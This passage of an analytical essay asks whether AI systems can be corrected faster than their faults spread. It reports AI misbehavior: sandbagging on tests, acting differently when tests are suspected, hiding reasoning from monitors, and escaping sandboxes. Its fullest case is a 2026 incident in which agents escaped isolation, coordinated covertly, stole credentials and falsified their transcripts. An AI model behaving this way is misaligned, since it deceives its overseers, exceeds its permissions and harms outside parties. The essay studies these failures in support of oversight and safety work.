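Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other commercial models that hacked their tests did not fail in the market. They were useful most of the time, and customers will accept a tool that occasionally cheats, particularly if the cheating is hard to see. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 programming jobs and do 800 properly. The first reports the other 200 as failures, while the second makes 100 of its failures appear to pass. A buyer who counts passed tests sees 900 successes against 800 and chooses the second agent, at least until the hidden faults cause trouble.

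Sales are also a proxy, and competition optimizes for them. The market corrects faults that buyers notice before their next purchase. But products with the disguised faults that Wentworth described can still sell well, as leaded gasoline did for decades. An agent can therefore be both profitable and untrustworthy, a possibility that the phrase "more ineffective than dangerous" leaves out.

Developers can respond to problems before customers do. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes a journalist's report that OpenAI slowed its training in 2026 because, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." OpenAI found the problem by looking for it. Its sales figures could not have revealed it, because no customer had used those models.

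Good intentions would help with this problem because a model trying to do what its user wanted would report a broken test instead of exploiting it, even if the designers had never thought of that exploit. But developers would probably train this disposition with the same kinds of reward model, and a model could learn to seem well-intentioned to its judge without being so. As with Wentworth's disguised faults, developers would need evidence from outside the training to tell which kind of model they had produced.

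## Whether tests and safeguards work on a system that can act on them

To find out whether a model is trustworthy or has only learned to look that way, developers have to test it and watch it at work. Both methods rely on the sixth condition, that a product does not work against its tests or its correction. A bridge meets this condition automatically. *Autonomy*, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, removes that guarantee. A system that chooses its own actions may act differently in a test than in use. If it has access to computers, it may also interfere with the test, the records of what it did or the software meant to stop it.

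### Volkswagen's emissions software

At least one ordinary product has detected when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published speed schedule, and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched that pattern, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

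Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have exposed it. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year and admitted the cheating only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

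The cars had no intentions. Engineers had written the rule that switched the controls on, so investigators had software to examine and people to prosecute. Nobody has to write such a rule for a language model. If developers reward good behavior in tests that differ noticeably from real work, training may produce a model that behaves well mainly in tests, even if everyone at the company is honest.

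### Models that recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and records of interactions from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. They scored the answers by the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

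A model's ability to recognize a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, looked for such a change. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one test, a model given chemistry questions found a document saying that developers would remove its chemistry knowledge if it scored above 50%. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

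The researchers then trained models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered those passages, models took fewer covert actions if the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more if it did not. So part of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests.

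Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.2% of runs. If it suspects a test in half of its real tasks, it will misbehave in 2.5% of them, more than 12 times the rate in testing. But if it also suspects a test in 96% of its real tasks, the testers' figure will be correct. The error comes from the difference in suspicion between testing and use, so a high rate of suspicion does not by itself make test results wrong.

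In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an article by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. This doesn't mean the model concluded each time that it was. A year earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The two tests were different, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they make it hard to assume that current models mistake tests for real work.

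### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Road tests caught Volkswagen because they measured the cars in ordinary use. The equivalent for an AI agent is a monitor, usually another AI model, that reviews what the agent does. It may also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can be far more effective than looking at actions and answers alone. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

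AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to forecast how oversight could degrade. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

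One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. When AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without written steps might also plan something forbidden without writing anything the monitor could read.

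The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Earlier research by OpenAI was more reassuring. It found that models had little control over their written reasoning, and even less after more training or longer thinking. Neither set of tests shows how often a model would hide its reasoning without being told to.

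In a third experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name.

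According to Ifeng, the 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of the total. The share of all runs that ended in an undetected escape was therefore

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The model's refusals prevented 64% of the possible escapes, and the sandbox and monitor together stopped 55% of the remaining attempts. In this experiment, the model's own disposition was slightly more effective than the external safeguards, but neither was enough alone. The experiment used a pre-release version of the model, with its safety protections turned off, in the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

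The main cause of the decline seems to be general progress. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If so, developers cannot restore the old level of monitorability by dropping one training method, because much of a model's capability also comes from pretraining. The finding fits OpenAI's explanation of why Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. The company told Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that the change was not intentional, and disputed a report in The Information that a new technique might be responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

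### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Companies run such tests to decide what protections a model needs before release. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products do, so that the tests would measure their full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

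OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had worked out a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

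Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, a form of reward hacking. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack, whereas METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

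The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, the records of their own behavior. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, changed what the cars did during a test but did not tamper with the measuring equipment.

The incident is especially troubling because the test itself caused the harm. A carmaker's crash test risks only the car and the wall. A test for dangerous abilities has to give a model some chance to use them, and a capable enough model may affect systems outside the test. Testers can restrict the environment further, but it then resembles real use less, and the model may more easily recognize it as a test. In its own tests, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment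 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that in a small number of runs the agents used this access against real people. OpenAI described separate cases at two outside testing partners, and Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI was also slow to understand what had happened. In late May, a team there had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Willison, who built a timeline from a talk by OpenAI, notes that the company learned it was responsible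 when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already canceled because the attackers had used them.

### Engineers learning from a failure

The engineering loop also worked in much of this story. Bridge and aircraft engineers have learned from much worse accidents, and here people noticed the failure, survived it and traced it in unusual detail. Within about five weeks of OpenAI discovering its own role, the company had published a technical report and outside investigators had published theirs.

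OpenAI already had most of the safeguards that these tests lacked. It was monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these tests. The company calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It also reran the tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These are large effects from measures outside the models' training, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce risk.

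The estimate probably somewhat overstates how well monitoring works. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for, and the agents in this incident wrote freely about their plans. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would do worse if the model wrote less of it down.

OpenAI then began requiring monitoring in training and testing whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly questionable ways to finish it. After its own incident, AISI suspended its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident.

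Others think such repairs leave the underlying problem in place. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argues that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix training but do not know how. OpenAI's findings give this view some support, because attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the environment had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and training had rewarded them. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) objects instead that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. Both objections suggest that OpenAI will need to keep making repairs, but neither shows that the repairs are useless.

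### A model that failed its tests

Tests still stop models from reaching the public. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work there, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a very competitive market, which makes the decision more convincing evidence than a promise to be careful.

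GPT-6.1 Astra's failure also shows that evaluation awareness has not made tests worthless. If models could reliably recognize alignment tests and behave well in them, it should have passed. The faults that tests catch are real, and finding them before release serves the same purpose as a vaccine trial.

But a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and customers have to decide how much to conclude from its release. The newer model may be free of the earlier one's faults, or it may only disguise them as Wentworth described. Evidence about what happens inside the model would help show which is true.

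### Looking inside the model

Developers can record and alter the numbers that make up a model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing tests, and misbehavior increased somewhat in some cases. The experiment gave a rough idea of how much the model's good behavior depended on suspecting a test. Anthropic could not have learned this by observing the model's behavior alone.

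Interpretability researchers have since lowered one of their ambitions, which was to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Google DeepMind's team turned away from that goal in 2025 to work directly on practical safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

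Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its internal activity into text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace that holds thoughts missing from the model's output. Such tools could partly make up for the decline in written reasoning, since they do not depend on what a model writes. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in its products, and uses related methods to investigate why models misbehaved. But Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

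This limitation is serious because a readable translation can still be wrong. If investigators find a plan to cheat in the translated text, they can look for other evidence of it, such as suspicious actions, but if they find nothing, they have no comparable way to confirm that there was nothing to find. For now, these tools are better at explaining known misbehavior than at ruling out misbehavior.

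AI developers have tools that weaken the comparison with espionage, in which an agency has to guess at the loyalty of its own staff. Unlike an agency, developers can, in some form, give a model the same temptation a thousand times, read a rough translation of its thoughts each time, and switch off its belief that anyone is watching. How much these tools help depends on whether they improve as fast as models' ability to work without visible reasoning.

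### Which failures good intentions would prevent

People use "misaligned" for several kinds of failure that need different remedies. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to get a supplier's invoice paid by Friday. If the agent ignores the invoice and copies itself to an outside computer, it is disobeying. If it pays a forged invoice because the email looked genuine, it has misjudged the situation. If the manager who must approve the payment is on vacation and the agent fakes her approval, it is pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means.

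In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents mostly pursued their assigned goals by forbidden means. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Ignorance explains only part of this behavior, since METR found that agents joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their work.

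Some agents came closer to disobedience when they stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first agent mistook this for authorization.

Intent alignment, which Christiano defines as a model trying to do what its operator wants, would have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and an agent trying to help with that would have reported that its task seemed impossible, which was true and useful. Such intent appears achievable at least some of the time, because some agents that discovered the group declined to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Getting every agent to behave that way is harder. If each of 1,200 agents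 independently had a 99% chance of declining, about 12 would still take part.

Good intentions would not have been enough for the agent that accepted a false authorization, because a well-meaning agent that is deceived will do the same harm as a malicious one. Isolation and monitoring still protect against this, and OpenAI's calculations suggest that they would also have stopped the attack by agents that knew it was out of bounds. So the incident does not show that good intentions were necessary. These agents lacked both better intentions and the company's existing safeguards, and either would probably have been enough.

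The two remedies may become less interchangeable as models improve. An agent that cheats on a task may have no reason to hide anything once the task is over. The agents in July tried to falsify their records only because they thought a scorer would read them. A disobedient model with lasting aims that conflicted with its developer's would have a reason to evade monitoring and deceive every inspector, so safeguards that work on a cheating agent might fail against it. The July agents' behavior provides little evidence that current models have such aims.

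### Observations that would favor each side

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how models behave in tests and in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. A developer could measure how often a model breaks rules in tests, then have outside auditors measure the same thing in a large random sample of its real work. If the two rates stayed close through several generations of models, the case for relying on tests and safeguards would be much stronger. If models broke rules several times as often in real use, and the gap grew as they became more capable, developers would need other grounds for trusting them.

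The case for external safeguards would also be stronger if companies' own monitors found most incidents within minutes, before anyone outside the company was harmed. It would be weaker if victims kept finding incidents first, as Hugging Face did, or if investigators began to find large-scale falsification of records where METR found only small amounts.

A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret. It could mean that models had stopped misbehaving or that they had become better at hiding it. To find out which, one team could train some models to misbehave secretly, and a second team could try to pick them out from honest ones using every available monitor and internal tool. The lack of incidents would be a good reason for reassurance if the second team kept succeeding as the models improved, but very weak evidence of good behavior if it began to fail.

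## Whether there is time to learn from failures

Catching a failure helps only if people can repair it before it does much more damage. OpenAI traced and explained the Hugging Face attack within weeks, which is quick for such an investigation. That may still be too slow if a faulty system spreads far in the meantime or a different system soon replaces it. Rapid spread and replacement make it harder to meet the fifth of the six conditions, that correction is faster than spread, and can also make it harder to meet the fourth, that failures are survivable.

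### Spread and correction

Suppose use of a faulty system doubles every T weeks, and people need L weeks to find the fault and fix it. By the time the fix arrives, use has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Harm usually depends on total use over the whole period. For each person using the system at the start, that comes to (T / ln 2) × (2^(L/T) − 1) weeks of use. If L is 12 weeks, the results are:

| Use doubles every | Growth before the fix | Weeks of use per starting user |
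|---|---|---|
| week | about 4,100 times | about 5,900 |
| 4 weeks | 8 times | about 40 |
| year | about 1.2 times | about 13 |

Fixing a fault sooner helps most when the technology is spreading fast. If people fix it in 6 weeks instead of 12, a technology that doubles every week grows 64-fold before the fix rather than 4,100-fold, while the growth of one that doubles every year hardly changes. But slow doubling does not protect people when the delay L lasts decades, as it did with leaded gasoline.

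The formula leaves out several things. No product can double its users every week for long, because it runs out of new ones. A developer that runs its software on its own computers can repair every copy overnight or switch the system off, however many people use it. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model that others have downloaded. But if a company moves 100 million customers to a faulty new version in one day, exposure starts at 100 million and the doubling time no longer matters. Companies can avoid this by releasing in stages, as Google does with changes to its search engine.

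The formula also holds only if the first fix works and people can still apply it. It isn't useful for the first critical try, or for a machine like the one Wiener feared, which does its damage before anyone can interrupt it.

### The case for slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses electrification as its main precedent. It cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that the gains from electric power were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners had to change their production lines and also how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they learned to do only through experiments in many industries.

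A technology can spread well before it produces gains, however. A badly wired motor can electrocute someone long before the factory profits from it. For the engineering loop, the important date is when people start to use a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the need for safety limits each round of learning. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades, because a company could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

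### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of driving a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles needed without any deaths is

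n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence this gives 275 million miles, by the same rule of three used in vaccine trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and called for regulations that could change as the technology did.

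The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million miles in the calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Every death counts regardless of blame, as in the human rate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software along the way, so the miles were not all driven by the same version.

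Less severe crashes are common enough to allow a clearer comparison. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while its cars had about 3. For crashes that caused any injury, the figures were about 1,020 and 180. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data.

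An outside study found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

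So in several American cities, a machine without good intentions can already drive more safely than people do. Its developers achieved this in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe, over many years and a few cities at a time.

### How long the repairs took

Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet, so its repairs ought to be quick. In practice some have taken a long time:

| Fault | Repair | Situation in late November 2026 |
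|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Update fully installed by November 17, 2025 | Most reported violations came after the update |
| Driving into closed freeway lanes | Recalls in June and November 2026 | Waymo was still working on a remedy |
| Mishandling an officer's directions at an intersection | Update finished on November 6, 2026 | Waymo considered it fixed |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not formally ask whether the school bus update had worked until almost a year after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update did not end the problem, but the number of later violations doesn't prove that it achieved nothing, because the fleet was also driving more by then. The freeway fault also came back. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction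 zones* describes the earlier recall, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the later one.

Remote updates shorten only the last stage of a repair. Engineers still have to work out why the car misread the scene, and someone has to check that the new software fixes the problem. These faults did limited damage mainly because the fleet was growing slowly. Waymo drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, according to Understanding AI, and about 17 million a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate of growth, monthly mileage would take well over a year to double, so even a slow repair can be finished before the cars are driving much more.

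Waymo was also able to halt freeway driving across the country when California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026. But stopping is not always safe. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan. Its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving Waymos and found that most of the cars' own mistakes came from too much caution, such as stopping where they should not have. An AI system that runs part of a hospital or a power grid would need a planned way to stop, and the people who depend on it would need a plan for when it does.

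IIHS warns that the present system could not continuously monitor a large expansion of robotaxis, because American regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

The AI Futures Project thinks the history of self-driving cars is weak evidence about future AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive need not take two decades, and future systems may learn as much from each mile as a person does, or more. This is a good argument about how fast AI could acquire a skill, but learning faster doesn't shorten the proof of safety. A perfect driver would still need 275 million miles to show by driving alone that it was as safe as people. Examiners can license a teenager after one short test because they already know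 a lot about how people drive, but they lack comparable knowledge about a new kind of AI.

### How fast AI is spreading

Government surveys suggest that American businesses are adopting AI at a moderate pace. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used it between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% into May. It was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to TechInformed. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) later put it at one in four firms.

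Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). The broader question would raise reported AI use even if actual use had not changed.

A rise from 18% to 25% in about eleven months means doubling in roughly two years. At that rate, use would grow by less than 10% during a 12-week repair, which is comfortable. Individual workers also use AI less intensively than one would expect from the totals. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. In organizations that had introduced AI, only 14% of employees strongly agreed in May that it had transformed how work gets done.

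But these surveys count users of AI in general, while a fault belongs to a particular version. A firm that already uses a chatbot may get the next version automatically on the day it comes out. If that version had a new fault, every firm that received it would have the fault too, but the share of firms using AI would not change. To know whether correction is keeping up, people would have to measure how each version spreads.

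The AI Futures Project also objects to such averages, because its members expect the most aggressive users to set the pace, above all AI companies, then governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they face none of the obstacles that slow down a hospital. In 2025 the project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US defense contracts with four AI developers.

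Whether slow adoption limits the harm from an unreliable AI model depends on who uses it first. If the model helps a furniture store write advertisements, slow adoption by other stores limits the harm. If it helps an AI company design and test its successor, that one company can pass the fault on to everyone who later uses the successor. But there are only a handful of AI companies and they are easy to identify, so regulators could watch them much more closely than they could watch millions of businesses.

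### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The AI companies matter more if AI is accelerating their research. Narayanan's view that AI will stay normal "unless and until" there is a discontinuity also depends on whether AI is speeding up that research. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

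It may seem odd that AI can write most of the code without making research faster. Simple arithmetic explains how it could. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of the time on a project and AI does it ten times as fast. The whole project would go only about 1.2 times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. If AI also sped up most of that work tenfold, so that it covered nine tenths of the project's original time, research would go more than five times as fast. Most of the gain comes after AI has taken over most of the work, so a company that has seen little speed-up so far cannot assume this will continue.

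In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to conflict with the October report, but both can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a lot of the work and only keeping progress steady. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the pace of progress.

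The strongest sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

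Bigger training runs alone are therefore a poor explanation. The data do not show that AI research assistants caused the change, since human researchers may have found better methods or data. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in what models can do. Even so, loss began falling much faster at one leading company, and OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

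Faster gains in pretraining could also slow the correction of faults, since they tend to come with a greater ability to reason without writing anything down. If monitors can no longer see models' reasoning while models are improving faster, investigators will need longer to find each fault and will have less time to do it.

Faster AI progress would also leave less time to learn from survivable failures. Suppose five years will pass between today's models and ones whose failures nobody could undo, and that learning from each failure takes 12 weeks. Developers could then learn from about 21 failures, one after another. If the same progress took a seventh of the time, they could learn from only three. The five years is only an assumption, but bridge engineers had far more than 21 collapses to learn from, and three failures would be very few.

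### The PHP flaws

AI can also help people fix problems faster. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

In this case, the faulty product had already spread as far as it could when knowledge of its flaws spread in October. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write working exploits before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported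 mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK (2026).

The defenders found the flaws first, wrote fixes and gained time by restricting access. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better tools for finding flaws can help defenders more than attackers. But five days is little time to rule out undetected break-ins, and thousands of separate organizations have to install a fix after it is written. If half of the remaining vulnerable sites installed the fix every two days, about 18% would still be exposed after five days.

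One emergency of this kind is manageable. But the same AI models can audit every other widely used program, and the people who install fixes work no faster than before. If such discoveries came every week, the organizations with the fewest technicians, including many schools and small hospitals, would fall behind first.

### Slow change that people cannot undo

Slow spread may not be as reassuring as the arguments above assume. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even gradual progress could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power.

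Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well although nobody has given them good intentions. A coffee company doesn't need to care about its customers. It sells them coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments likewise depend on taxes from people who work. They think this dependence on people protects them at least as much as voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

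AI could remove that dependence in steps. A company that hands decisions to AI outcompetes one that keeps people in charge. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earn those profits can use them to influence the law. Total output may rise the whole time, so the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

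L would keep growing in the formula for spread and correction. People might notice the problem early and still find, after twenty years, that too few of them had the skills, income or political influence to reverse it. Good intentions in each AI system would not be enough to prevent this, because competition would push operators to hand over more to the systems even if every system faithfully did what its operator wanted.

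There are good reasons to doubt parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were not replying to it, expect people to move to other work. The price of an automated task falls, and people are paid for whatever machines still can't do. Labor's share of American income has stayed near 60% through a century of mechanization. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI may be able to do the new jobs as well.

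Employment shows little sign of it so far. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI and 319,000 additional construction jobs from building data centers, in a workforce of well over 150 million. These figures fit both views, because Kulveit and colleagues describe what would happen after AI becomes much more capable.

The step from lost wages to lost political power is also uncertain. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them. Some governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens very little say, which fits the argument, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, earns a great deal from it and remains a democracy. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the laws and habits a country has before its government stops relying on workers for money, and it makes permanent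 disempowerment look more avoidable than the paper does.

### How to tell whether correction is falling behind

Several measurements would show whether people are losing the race to correct AI systems:

| Measurement | Sign that correction is falling behind |
|---|---|
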